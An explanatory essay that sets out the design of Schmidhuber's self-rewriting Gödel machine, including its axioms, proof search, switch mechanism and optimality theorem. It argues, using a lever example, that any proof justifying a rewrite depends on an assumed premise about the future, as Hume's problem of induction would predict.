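# Gödel machines and the problem of induction: can a self-improving theorem prover justify changing itself?

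## What are the Gödel machine and the problem of induction?

A Gödel machine is a design for a computer program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. The problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, is the philosophical question of what justifies inferring things people have not observed from things they have, such as tomorrow's sunrise from past ones. This problem matters for Gödel machines because any benefit from a rewrite comes in the future, so a program that must prove the benefit in advance needs premises about how the world will behave. Hume argued that logic cannot establish such premises, and that any argument for them from experience is circular.

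### The proposal and its history

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003) while working at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Lugano, Switzerland. The paper's first version is dated 25 September 2003 and its fifth December 2006. A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and may be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs about the machine itself, using premises and inference rules, called axiom system A, that cover the machine's hardware, code, goal and surroundings. If the search finds a proof that a particular change to the code would do better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, the machine makes the change, which may also replace the proof searcher.

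The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 found a way to code statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so that a formula could describe its own provability. Schmidhuber's program likewise contains a full description of itself, so it can prove theorems about its own future behaviour. Gödel used his method to show that any formal system rich enough for arithmetic is either inconsistent or unable to prove some true statements. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

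The idea of self-improving machines predates the Gödel machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Schmidhuber's paper does not cite Good, but in a later lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, he describes his machines as "in a certain sense" a formal version of Good's remarks. Schmidhuber's machine uses proof to tell a better design from a worse one, a test that Good's argument does not include.

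In the 1990s, before he proposed the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues built programs that modified themselves and periodically undid changes that had not visibly led to faster reward. A few years later, Marcus Hutter designed algorithms that searched for proofs, but their proof searcher could not be changed. The Gödel machine combines self-modification with proof search and can change any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

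Schmidhuber favors proof over trial partly because a machine with a single life cannot try out a way of behaving for its whole life and then pick another. Proving how such a trial would have gone can be much faster. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, a journal restatement of the design, Schmidhuber (2009) adds that he prefers theorems because they stay proved, while rules of thumb are replaced by better ones the next year. Both the 2006 version and the 2009 article leave open the practical question of which useful theorems a builder should put in from the start so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

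### Proof, consistency and soundness

An axiom is a statement assumed without proof in a formal system. An inference rule allows a new statement to be derived from earlier ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, allows "Q" to be derived from "P" and "if P then Q". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, and a theorem is any statement that has a proof. A program can check a proof line by line, because checking requires no insight into the proof's subject.

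A correct proof guarantees a true conclusion only if its axioms are true. Schmidhuber uses the example of a machine with a lever in front of it to show how easy some proofs are. If the machine's only axiom about the lever is that every press gives one unit of reward, a little arithmetic proves that 1,000 presses give 1,000 units. But if the actual lever jams after its hundredth press and gives nothing from then on, 1,000 presses give only 100 units.

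The theory is still consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms, because a lever that never jams is possible and would make the axiom true. But the theory is not sound, because some of its theorems are false of the lever it describes. For example, "Press 101 pays one unit" is false, even though its proof is valid. Modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood, so the axiom must be false. Checking the proof won't reveal this, and the record of payments won't reveal it until press 101.

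The difference matters for Schmidhuber's central result, which is that making a rewrite backed by a proof is better than waiting for any alternative the machine might find later. The theorem assumes that A is consistent, but whether the machine actually gets the reward depends on whether A is sound.

### Expected utility and priors

Most environments are less predictable than a lever with a fixed rule, so the machine has to reason about averages. Utility is a number for how well things go, and Schmidhuber's standard choice is the total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Expected utility is the average of that number over the possible futures, with each future weighted by its probability:

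$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

In this formula, *r*(τ) is the reward at time step τ, *t* is the present step, *T* is the last step, *s* is the state of the machine, and *Env* is the state of its environment. *E* is the weighted average, and μ gives the probabilities of the environment's possible responses.

If nobody knows μ, the axioms can at most narrow it to a set of candidate environments. One way to proceed is to weight the candidates with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments that is fixed before any observation.

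The lever example shows how the prior determines which choice the machine can prove is best. Suppose that 1,000 presses remain and the machine must commit permanently to one of two levers. In one candidate environment, the first lever never jams and yields 1,000 units in total. In the other, it jams after press 100 and yields 100. The second lever yields half a unit per press for certain, or 500 in total. If the prior gives the first environment a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the first lever's expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910, and the machine should choose it. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the expected utility is 460, so the machine should choose the second lever.

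### Hume's argument

Hume first gave the argument in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, from his *Enquiry* (1748), gives a shorter and better-known version, with bread as the example. Bread that looks a certain way has always nourished me, so the next loaf that looks that way will nourish me. Everyone draws this inference, and Hume does not ask them to stop. He asks what connects the premise, which is about loaves already eaten, to the conclusion, which is about a different loaf.

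Our experience of bread covers only the loaves we have eaten and the times we ate them, so concluding that the next loaf will nourish us requires the further premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers now call this the uniformity principle. Hume then looks for an argument that would establish it, and he thinks only two kinds are possible.

One kind of reasoning is demonstration, which we use in geometry and arithmetic. Three times five equals half of thirty whatever the world contains, and Euclid's theorems would hold even if there were no triangles in nature. Hume calls such truths relations of ideas, and we can recognize them because denying one leads to a contradiction. The uniformity principle fails this test. We can easily conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt, or of trees that flourish in December and decay in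 June. These things may never happen, but describing them involves no contradiction, so demonstration can't rule them out and therefore can't establish the principle.

The other way to argue for the uniformity principle is from experience, by inferring that nature will stay regular because it has been regular so far. But this is also an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it needs the principle as much as the inference about the loaf did. Hume writes that arguing for the principle this way is "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question."

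Hume considers the reply that past loaves may show that bread has a hidden power to nourish, which the next loaf will share. He grants the power for the sake of argument. But we see only the next loaf's colour and texture, and we still need a reason to think that the same look will go with the same power on another day. Answering that it always has raises the same question again, however often the answer is repeated. Another objection is that Hume's own conduct refutes him, since he eats his bread like everyone else. He agrees about his conduct, writing "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", but he is asking for the reasoning behind it.

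Hume thought that we make inductive inferences out of habit. After seeing flame with heat enough times, we expect heat when we see flame, without any argument. Henderson notes in *The Problem of Induction*, a survey of the debate, that commentators disagree about how far Hume meant to go. Some read him as concluding that inductive inferences lack justification, others as concluding only that no chain of reasoning produces them. Even the second, weaker reading is a problem for a Gödel machine. People can fall back on habit when they have no argument, and the machine's initial learning program might do something similar, but the rule for rewriting code requires a proof, which habit can't provide.

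Mathematical induction shares only its name with the problem of induction. It is a rule for proving that something holds for every positive whole number. If it holds for 1, and if whenever it holds for *n* it also holds for *n* + 1, then it holds for all of them. The conclusion cannot be false if both premises are true, so the rule is deductive and a Gödel machine can use it freely. The machine could prove that every press of the lever pays, given that the first press pays and that after any paying press the next one pays too. Hume's problem concerns the second premise, which the rule does not supply and no run of payments establishes.

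### Where the two meet

Hume's argument does not by itself show that a Gödel machine is impossible. Henderson points out that a deductive argument can have a conclusion about matters of fact if its premises are also about matters of fact. Hume's first step rules out only demonstrations whose premises are all truths of reason. A machine whose axioms describe its environment can deduce as much about the future as those axioms imply.

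Hume illustrated the limits of abstract reasoning with an example from mechanics. Once an engineer knows that the force of a moving body depends on its mass and velocity, geometry can help him work out how a small force might raise a great weight. But Hume says the law itself comes from experience, and abstract reasoning could not have brought anyone closer to discovering it.

Schmidhuber answers the doubt that formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world by arguing that a machine given the standard axioms for probability and expected reward can reason about uncertain outcomes, as human researchers do when they prove theorems about learning in random environments. He is right, but the axioms of probability are what Hume called relations of ideas. They determine how to combine probabilities, but not which probabilities to start with.

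Suppose the machine makes 100 trial presses on the first lever before it commits itself, and every press pays. These observations don't help it choose between the two sets of weights. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Both candidates gave each of the 100 payments a probability of 1, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 stay the same, as do weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Over the remaining 900 presses, the first lever's expected payout is 810 under the first set of weights and 360 under the second, while the other lever is sure to pay 450. Two machines with the same observations and correct arithmetic will therefore choose different levers if they started with different weights.

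The example is extreme because the two candidates agree about everything the machine has seen. Observations often do change the weights. For example, a candidate in which the lever jams after 50 presses would have been ruled out long ago. But however many presses have been rewarded, we can always describe a lever that rewards exactly that many and then stops, and only the prior determines how seriously to take that possibility. Logic alone does not settle what the lever will do next, so a proof that it is worthwhile to keep pressing has to start from some such weighting or from another premise about the lever's future behavior.

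## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

A proof that justifies a rewrite needs more than a premise about the lever's future. The machine also has to prove what its own code will do, how long the code will take and how much reward will result. In the 2006 version of his paper, Schmidhuber describes an example machine in enough detail for a reader to follow a proof from the axioms to the rewrite.

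### The machine and its surroundings

The machine has a single life, which runs in steps from 1 to *T*, and its builder need not know *T* in advance. At each step the hardware performs one elementary operation. The contents of the machine's memory, programs and data alike, form a single string of zeros and ones, the state *s*. The state of everything outside the machine is *Env*. A fixed function *F*, which represents the hardware, gives each new state of the machine from what came just before:

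$$s(t) = F(s(t-1),\, Env(t-1))$$

*Env* also changes from step to step, possibly at random, and its changes can depend on the machine's earlier outputs.

The named parts of *s* are *time*, where the hardware counts the steps; *x*, which holds inputs from the environment; *y*, which holds outputs to it; and *p*, the software. For the lever machine, *y* would hold the command to press and *x* would hold the payment. At step 1, *p* contains the proof searcher and an initial policy, *e*(1), which deals with the environment. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning a method that learns from rewards which actions to take, can serve as *e*(1). It might press the lever at random at first and more often once pressing has paid.

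The policy and the proof searcher run side by side. Bas Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group who was then building a Gödel machine, calls them the Solver and the Searcher in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He says they need a Scheduler to divide the processor's time between them. The Searcher can also rewrite the Scheduler, and one of the simplest rewrites Schmidhuber mentions would only change how much time each program gets.

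The goal is the utility function *u* from the previous section, the expected sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the machine's life. Because the sum runs over time steps, proof search uses up steps in which the machine could have been pressing the lever. An action that prolongs the machine's life can raise *u* by adding steps in which to earn reward. Schmidhuber lets the builder choose a different function, such as the worst-case reward or the reward per unit of time, as long as a formula can express it.

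### What the machine takes as given

The axiom system A is part of *p*. Its axioms fall into six groups:

| Group | Subject | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | How each operation changes *s* | Unless a jump is due, the address of the next instruction goes up by one |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of actions and computation | The input "11" in a certain place adds 3 to the total reward |
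| Environment | How the outside world may respond to outputs | Every press of the lever pays one unit |
| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Arithmetic, probability, statistics and operations on strings | The probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to one |
| Initial state | The contents of *s* at step 1 | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | *u* is the expected total reward over the rest of life |

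In the machine, each axiom is a formula. Here is Schmidhuber's reward example in simplified notation, where *R*(*a*, *b*) is the total reward between steps *a* and *b*, and *s*₁₇:₁₈ is a pair of bits that only inputs can change:

$$\text{if } s_{17:18}(b) = 11, \text{ then } R(a,b) = 3 + R(a,b-1) \qquad (1 \leq a < b \leq T)$$

In words, whenever those two bits are both 1, the total is 3 higher than it was one step earlier.

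Together, the hardware and initial state axioms let the machine work out what any program on it will do, including its own proof searcher. The axioms can describe *p* even though *p* contains them because, as Schmidhuber points out, software can include a program that prints the software. Such a program holds instructions for producing its own text, so it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself.

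The environment axioms may be much weaker than the one about the lever, stating only that the unknown distribution μ belongs to a set *M* of possible distributions. The choice of *M* raises Hume's problem. The machine can then look for proofs of conclusions that hold for every μ in *M*. In Schmidhuber's example of such a theorem, if certain patterns occur in the machine's memory and inputs, then at some step within the next 15,597, another input pattern will appear with a probability above 99.8 per cent. The machine can use this theorem without knowing the true μ.

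### How the machine builds a proof

The proof searcher tries out proof techniques, which are programs that produce proofs. A short technique can produce a long proof, just as a short loop can print a million lines. Techniques can read any part of *s*, but they can write only to a scratch area and, through special instructions, to two other places: *proof*, which holds the proof so far, and *switchprog*, which holds a candidate program for carrying out a rewrite. There are six special instructions:

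- *get-axiom(n)* adds the *n*th axiom to the proof.
- *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies the *k*th inference rule, for example modus ponens, to lines *m* and *n* and adds the result.
- *delete-theorem(m)* removes a line to free memory, after which later steps cannot use it.
- *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies a piece of the scratch area into *switchprog*.
- *check()* tests whether the last line is a target theorem and, if there is time, starts the switch.
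- *state2theorem(m, n)* reads bits *m* to *n* of the machine's state and adds what it finds to the proof as a theorem.

The searcher interrupts any technique that tries to apply a rule to lines the rule doesn't fit. Every line in the proof is therefore an axiom, an observation or a consequence of earlier lines, so the machine needs no separate proof checker.

The instruction *state2theorem* is unusual because it adds a line to the proof without deriving it from earlier lines. Without it, the machine could prove only what follows from its axioms, which generally don't determine which inputs will arrive. Suppose the lever produces a reward at step 500 and the reward appears in *x*. A proof technique can read *x* and add a theorem stating its contents at that step. Schmidhuber justifies this by saying that the computation so far has already shown the theorem to be true. He also notes that running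 a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs, and *state2theorem* lets a proof use the result.

Each observation needs a time label because the machine's memory changes. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls *state2theorem(6, 9)* at step 7,770,000 and obtains the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The instruction uses the 5,555 steps in between to make some checks and read the clock. The theorem remains true even if those bits change later, because it is only about step 7,775,555.

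The checks are needed because some parts of memory change while the machine is reading them, such as the address of the next instruction or the variables that the reading routine itself uses. A reading of such a part could contradict what the hardware axioms imply, and in standard logic a contradiction lets the machine prove any statement, including one that justifies a disastrous rewrite. So *state2theorem* first tests whether the bits might change during the reading, and adds no theorem if they might. The machine can sometimes deduce a value that it cannot read directly, and the hardware could also save copies of its fastest-changing variables at regular intervals.

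Steunebrink ran into the same difficulty in practice. He told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning methods commonly assume that their data don't change during reasoning, and that this assumption fails when the data include the reasoner's own changing state. His programming system, Sleight, divides a machine's operation into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, so a machine running on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself. By default, Sleight pauses a process while another process inspects it. In October 2013 he considered the technical problem of self-inspection at any moment solved, but he had not finished his Gödel machine.

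Careful timing doesn't help if a faulty memory chip returns the wrong bit. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine would have no certain theorems, only statements that are true with some probability.

Even with perfect hardware, *state2theorem* supplies only records of past steps, so the machine has to combine them with an axiom about the environment to prove anything about the next press.

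### The target theorem and the switch

The decision to rewrite depends on one bit of memory, *switchbit*, which starts at 0. As long as it stays at 0, the machine keeps running *p* and searching for proofs. If it becomes 1, the machine will hand control to *switchprog*. A target theorem compares the utility of these two courses at some step *t*₁:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'1'}),\, Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'0'}),\, Env(t_1)]$$

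The symbol ⊕ marks a substitution. The left side uses the machine's state at *t*₁ with *switchbit* set to 1, and the right side uses the same state with *switchbit* set to 0. The machine and its surroundings are otherwise the same on both sides, so any difference in utility must come from the bit's effect on what happens next.

The substitution matters because the machine may be deterministic. If it is, *switchbit* will have only one value at *t*₁, and an ordinary "if" statement about the other value would be true merely because its condition is false. For example, "if the machine switches, it earns a million units" is true of any machine that doesn't switch. The target theorem avoids this problem because *u* gives a value to any state, including states the machine will never be in.

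The step *t*₁ must be slightly in the future, since checking and switching take time. When *check()* finds a target theorem at the end of the proof, it tests whether it can still set *switchbit* before *t*₁. If not, it stops, and nothing changes. If so, it sets the bit to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed and transfers control to *switchprog*. No other instruction can set the bit or start *switchprog*. *Switchprog* can overwrite all of *s*, including *p*, except for parts reserved for the hardware, such as *time* and *x*.

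Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, which replaces ">" with "≥":

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'1'}),\, Env(t_1)] \geq u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = \text{'0'}),\, Env(t_1)]$$

In the relaxed version, the machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse, so it may make changes that gain nothing. Schmidhuber illustrates this version with an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should leave now and settle the details on the way. He expects limited rewrites like this one to be easier to justify than complete ones, because they leave most later choices open.

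Some of the rewrites Schmidhuber considers are much larger. A machine might prove that its policy should carry out experiments, because what it can expect to learn is worth more than the reward it gives up meanwhile. A machine with a known life of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. It may also add theorems that follow from its original axioms, or replace the axioms with those theorems. In an environment where all the reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher and only repeat that action.

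A Gödel machine may replace its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine count each payment as a million units. The rewrite would lead to no additional payments and would use up time, so the machine cannot justify it under the current function.

### How the proof searcher divides its time

The simplest way to find a proof is to list all possible proofs in order of length, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's initial searcher, Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), searches through proof techniques instead. It adapts universal search, a method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. The builder assigns each technique *w* a fixed weight *P*(*w*) in advance, and this weight determines the technique's share of the search time. If the programming language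 has *K* instructions, one natural choice is *P*(*w*) = *K*^(−*l*(*w*)), where *l*(*w*) is the number of instructions in *w*. This gives shorter techniques more time.

The search goes through phases *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase *i*, the searcher runs every technique *w* whose weight *P*(*w*) is at least 2^(−*i*) for up to 2^*i* × *P*(*w*) steps, clearing the scratch area after each one. Each new phase doubles the step limit for every technique from the phase before and gives some longer techniques their first try. The search doesn't depend on predicting which techniques will finish, and a technique stuck in an endless loop can use only the steps allotted to it.

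Suppose the language has 16 instructions. A technique with three instructions has a weight of 1/4,096, or 2^(−12). It gets one step in phase 12, two in phase 13 and 1,024 in phase 22. If it needs 1,000 steps to produce a proof, it succeeds in phase 22, after at most about 8.4 million steps in the whole search.

Schmidhuber proves that this method is optimal up to a constant factor. If some technique *w* can prove theorems of difficulty *k* in at most *f*(*k*) steps, then BIOPS needs at most a fixed multiple of *f*(*k*)/*P*(*w*) steps. Computer scientists write this bound as O(*f*(*k*)), leaving out constant factors such as 1/*P*(*w*), which does not depend on *k*. A search can be optimal in this sense even when the constant is enormous. If the technique in the example had 20 instructions instead of three and still needed 1,000 steps, the search could take up to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ steps, or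 about 78 billion years at a billion steps per second.

Schmidhuber criticizes Levin's universal search and Hutter's algorithms for constants of this kind, which he says are typically far above 10^1000. Their search procedures can't change, so they never escape the slowdown. A Gödel machine can in principle do better, because *u* counts every step and the searcher is part of the code that the machine may rewrite. However, the original searcher has to find the first improvement to itself at its original speed. Schmidhuber writes that O()-optimality need not matter once the machine has made a useful rewrite after some initial fraction of its lifetime. But his theorem doesn't guarantee that this fraction will be small, or that the rewrite will happen within the machine's lifetime.

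If a rewrite leaves the searcher in place, later searches can build on earlier ones. The searcher can keep the technique that succeeded, spend half its time on techniques that begin with it, and spend the other half on fresh ones. Schmidhuber took this strategy from his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, which he has tested on other tasks. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports that OOPS took about 0.3 days on a personal computer to learn to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It then reused parts of that solution and, within a few more days, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, for up to 30 disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves. These results show that reusing code can greatly speed up a search, but the experiments did not involve proofs about future reward, and a program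 can check a solution to the puzzle by running it.

The weights *P* are a kind of prior over proof techniques, whereas the prior in the lever example was over environments. Bad weights only delay a proof, but a false environment axiom can make a false statement provable.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to show that the machine won't accept a small improvement and miss a much better one it would have found soon afterwards, even though a target theorem appears to concern only the rewrite currently in *switchprog*. The theorem applies to any utility function that a formula can express, and it assumes that A is consistent. Under these conditions, if the machine has proved a target theorem for its current *switchprog*, starting that program has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one later.

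In the proof, the machine can either run *switchprog* now or leave *switchbit* at 0 and continue searching. The utility of continuing already accounts for everything the search would later find and any utility lost by waiting for it. If a better rewrite were worth waiting for, continuing would have the higher utility, and the machine could not prove that switching is better.

Suppose the old code would earn 500 units over the rest of the machine's life, and the machine finds a rewrite that would earn 600 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would soon find another rewrite that brings the total to 900, and waiting for it would lose 10, then continuing to search is worth 890. The target theorem for the 600-unit rewrite is therefore false, even though that rewrite is better than the old code. If the first rewrite kept the proof searcher, the machine might get both improvements, and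 the utility of switching would include the later one.

Now suppose that the only other good rewrite would earn 10,000 units, but the searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find the proof for it. The 10,000-unit rewrite then adds nothing to the value of continuing to search, which stays at 500, so the 600-unit rewrite counts as "globally optimal". In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber explains the phrase more modestly as meaning that no alternative the search could still find is worth waiting for. The comparison depends on the machine's utility function, axioms, available resources and initial searcher, so a machine with a different searcher might have found the 10,000-unit rewrite on its first day.

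The theorem also assumes only that A is consistent, but its proof requires more. The last step says that the machine could not prove a target theorem if continuing were in fact better. This requires that A prove no false target theorems, which is a form of soundness, and the jamming lever example showed that consistency does not guarantee soundness. Consistency is enough if "higher utility" means "higher utility according to A", but then the theorem adds little to the target theorem. The demanding statement that the machine has to prove before each rewrite prevents it from rewriting itself when continuing would be better.

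The same proof requirement is supposed to protect the machine from its later changes. A rewrite might install a faulty proof searcher that later ruins the program. But the utility of a rewrite covers the rest of the machine's life, including any damage from the rewrites that follow. Schmidhuber says the system's "meta-levels" collapse into one, so the machine doesn't need a second program to supervise the first, or a third to supervise the second. However, to evaluate a rewrite that keeps a proof searcher, the machine has to reason about what that searcher will later prove, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult.

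### Which improvements the machine misses

A machine that requires proof before changing itself will miss some changes that would have helped it. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some truths cannbe proved from the machine's axioms, A. A builder who notices such a truth can add it as an axiom, but the larger system will also have truths it cannot prove. Schmidhuber concedes that some of these unprovable truths may be target theorems, and that for some environments and utility functions the machine will never prove any target theorem.

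Schmidhuber also discusses Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can decide for every program whether it has the property. Schmidhuber rejects the extreme reading that only trivial improvements would then be provable, because the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a typical Gödel machine will deal with a limited number of events in its lifetime. Researchers also regularly prove useful results about particular programs, although no method works for all of them.

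A finite lifetime makes some proofs possible in principle, but the machine may still run out of time to find them. Suppose the machine spends a tenth of its time on a routine that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, because finding one would bring a large reward. If there is no such number within the machine's reach, deleting the routine would be an improvement. The machine can reach only finitely many numbers, so it could prove that none of them qualifies by checking each one. But that would take about as long as the search itself, so the machine would need a shorter proof to benefit. Schmidhuber also accepts that a realistic machine cannot benefit from an improvement whose value it cannot prove with the time and memory it has.

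He finds these limits acceptable because, if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is a reasonable comparison between human and machine provers. But human programmers often adopt a change because it worked in tests, and the initial Gödel machine cannot rewrite itself on that basis alone.

### One rewrite from start to finish

To prove a target theorem, the machine only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. He suggests it may be easy to prove that this is worth the short time it takes to change the code. He does not write out the proof, but we can use some invented numbers to see what it would involve.

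Suppose the subroutine compares two 64-bit strings and takes 128 steps each time. Around step 5,000,000, a proof technique reads the subroutine's code with *state2theorem*, retrieves hardware axioms with *get-axiom*, and combines them with *apply-rule* to prove that each comparison takes 128 steps. In the scratch area, it writes a new version that compares two bits at a time. It then proves that this version always gives the same answer as the original but takes 64 steps.

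Next the technique uses *set-switchprog* to place a program in *switchprog*. This program will copy the new version over the old one, reset *switchbit* to 0 and return control to *p*. It will also change the scheduling so that, once the search has made up the time lost to the switch, *e*(1) can use the steps the faster subroutine saves.

The technique now has to compare the two values of *switchbit*, and it sets *t*₁ = 5,200,000. Suppose the hardware axioms show that the switch takes 1,000 steps, and that the searcher will call the subroutine at least 1,000 more times before it could make any other rewrite. The new version saves 64 steps per call, or at least 64,000 over those calls. After 16 calls the search has made up the steps spent on the switch, and later savings go to *e*(1). If a press takes 100 steps and *e*(1) uses all its extra time for pressing, the net saving of at least 63,000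 steps allows at least 630 more presses.

The proof also has to cover the rest of the machine's life. The searcher keeps all its abilities and roughly its old schedule, which suggests that it will find the same rewrites as it would have without the change. But the extra payments will change the contents of *x*, and a later technique that reads *x* may produce a different proof. The machine therefore has to show that it won't lose more from such differences than it gains from the 630 presses. This may be easy in a simple environment, as Schmidhuber suggests, but the faster subroutine alone doesn't guarantee it.

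If the technique completes the proof at step 5,150,000, it calls *check()*, which finds a target theorem on the last line and confirms that enough time remains before *t*₁. *check()* then sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until step 5,200,000 has passed and starts *switchprog*. The new subroutine replaces the old one, and the search continues. If the technique had set *t*₁ to 5,150,001, *check()* would have run out of time and stopped, and the machine would have needed another proof with a later *t*₁.

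Nearly all of this proof concerns the machine itself. The machine can prove from the hardware axioms and its code that the new subroutine is twice as fast and that the time saved allows 630 more presses. To prove that those presses will yield reward, it also needs an environment axiom, such as one stating that every press yields one unit. If the axioms allowed that the lever might already be permanently jammed, the extra presses might yield nothing, and the machine could not prove the strict target theorem without some premise about how likely that is.

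## Where does an assumption about the future enter the proof?

The faster subroutine saved the machine time, but the machine could count that time as a gain only if it had an axiom about what the lever would pay. The same holds for any rewrite whose benefit reaches the machine through its inputs. The argument has five steps:

1. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving a target theorem.
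2. A target theorem compares two expected sums of future reward, and reward arrives as input.
3. The machine's records, code and hardware do not entail anything about future inputs.
4. The proof therefore needs a premise that links future inputs to something the machine already has, and A must contain that premise.
5. By Hume's argument, logic cannot establish the linking premise and experience can do so only in a circle, so the builder has assumed it.

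### Why the records are not enough

Under Schmidhuber's definitions, a Gödel machine can rewrite itself only after proving a target theorem, and reward is one of its inputs. The claim that nothing about future inputs follows from the machine's records, code and hardware needs an argument.

Two environments could have sent the machine exactly the same inputs so far, even though every later press of the lever earns a reward in one and none does in the other. Everything the machine can read from its memory is true in both. Its hardware axioms are also true in both, because Schmidhuber restricts them to parts of the machine's state "other than environmental inputs". Anything the machine can prove from these premises alone must therefore be true in both environments. The claim that pressing will earn more reward than not pressing is true in only one, so the machine cannot prove it from these premises.

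An assumption about the future can enter the proof only through *get-axiom*, because every other line is an observation of a past step or a consequence of earlier lines. The machine can't avoid this by rewriting itself to include a new environment axiom, since it would first have to prove the target theorem for that rewrite from the old axioms.

Only the environment axioms in A could contain the link. The axioms of arithmetic and probability hold whatever the lever does, and the initial state axioms describe only step 1. The utility axioms, and the values that the reward axioms assign to inputs, express what the builder wants, so the lever's behavior cannot falsify them. The hardware axioms do not cover the inputs.

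Schmidhuber openly acknowledges this dependence. When he describes a machine that spends ten of its 100 years building faster hardware, he says it might find the proof given "axioms restricting the possible behaviors of the environment". His survey of the history and future of artificial intelligence, *2006* (2007), lists among the contents of the original software "whatever is known about the (probabilistic) environment". Hume's question is about the word "known". A builder who has worked with levers for years knows what rewards they have given, but has to infer from those observations what reward this lever will give. The inference may be sensible, but the machine receives only its conclusion, as an axiom.

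Schmidhuber's use of the lever makes the step easy to miss. He considers a Gödel machine whose initial policy is Hutter's AIXI(*t,l*), a method that examines a huge number of proofs before it takes its first action. Such a machine may quickly prove that it should stop this search and press a lever. To show this, Schmidhuber constructs an environment in which pressing the lever earns the most reward, along with a simple axiom system that allows a short proof. Because he defines both the environment and the axioms that describe it, they are bound to agree, but someone building the machine in the real world writes only the axioms and has no such guarantee.

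### Which environments can a builder allow?

Schmidhuber lists several choices for *M*, the set of distributions that might govern the environment. These choices differ in how much they imply about what a lever will do next after it has paid on each of 100 presses.

At its loosest, *M* contains every distribution that a program can compute from the history so far, or even every distribution that a program can approach in the limit. The restriction to computable distributions is already an assumption. Asked about environments that no program can compute, Schmidhuber notes that many physicists describe the world with real numbers, most of which are incomputable. For the lever, though, this choice of *M* excludes almost nothing. One short program computes a lever that always pays, and another computes a lever that pays 100 times and then stops. Both distributions belong to *M*, and that alone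 gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

Alternatively, the environment may be an unknown deterministic program drawn from the Speed Prior, a distribution Schmidhuber devised that gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. This assumption determines how probable each environment is, as well as which environments are possible. Schmidhuber's example is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour and searches for hidden fuel depots. Its reward is proportional to how long it lives, up to 100 years. The robot doesn't know how its surroundings will react, but it can use the Speed Prior to compute near-optimal predictions. This result assumes that the robot's world was drawn from the Speed Prior, and finding depots, however many, would not prove that assumption.

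A more restrictive choice is a Markovian interface, in which the current input always identifies the state of the environment. Suppose the lever's only inputs to the machine are "paid" and "not paid", and that each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. The input after press 100 was the same as after press 50, so the environment was in the same state and the chance that the next press pays is the same. This rules out a lever that stops paying after exactly 100 presses, because it would need a counter that isn't part of the input. The assumption is a technical version of the uniformity principle, applied to one lever. It doesn't fix the chance of a payment, because the machine's record could come from a lever that always pays or, with enormous luck, from one that pays half the time.

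In the most restrictive case, the axioms describe a completely predictable environment. If one axiom is "Every press yields one unit," the rest of the proof is only arithmetic.

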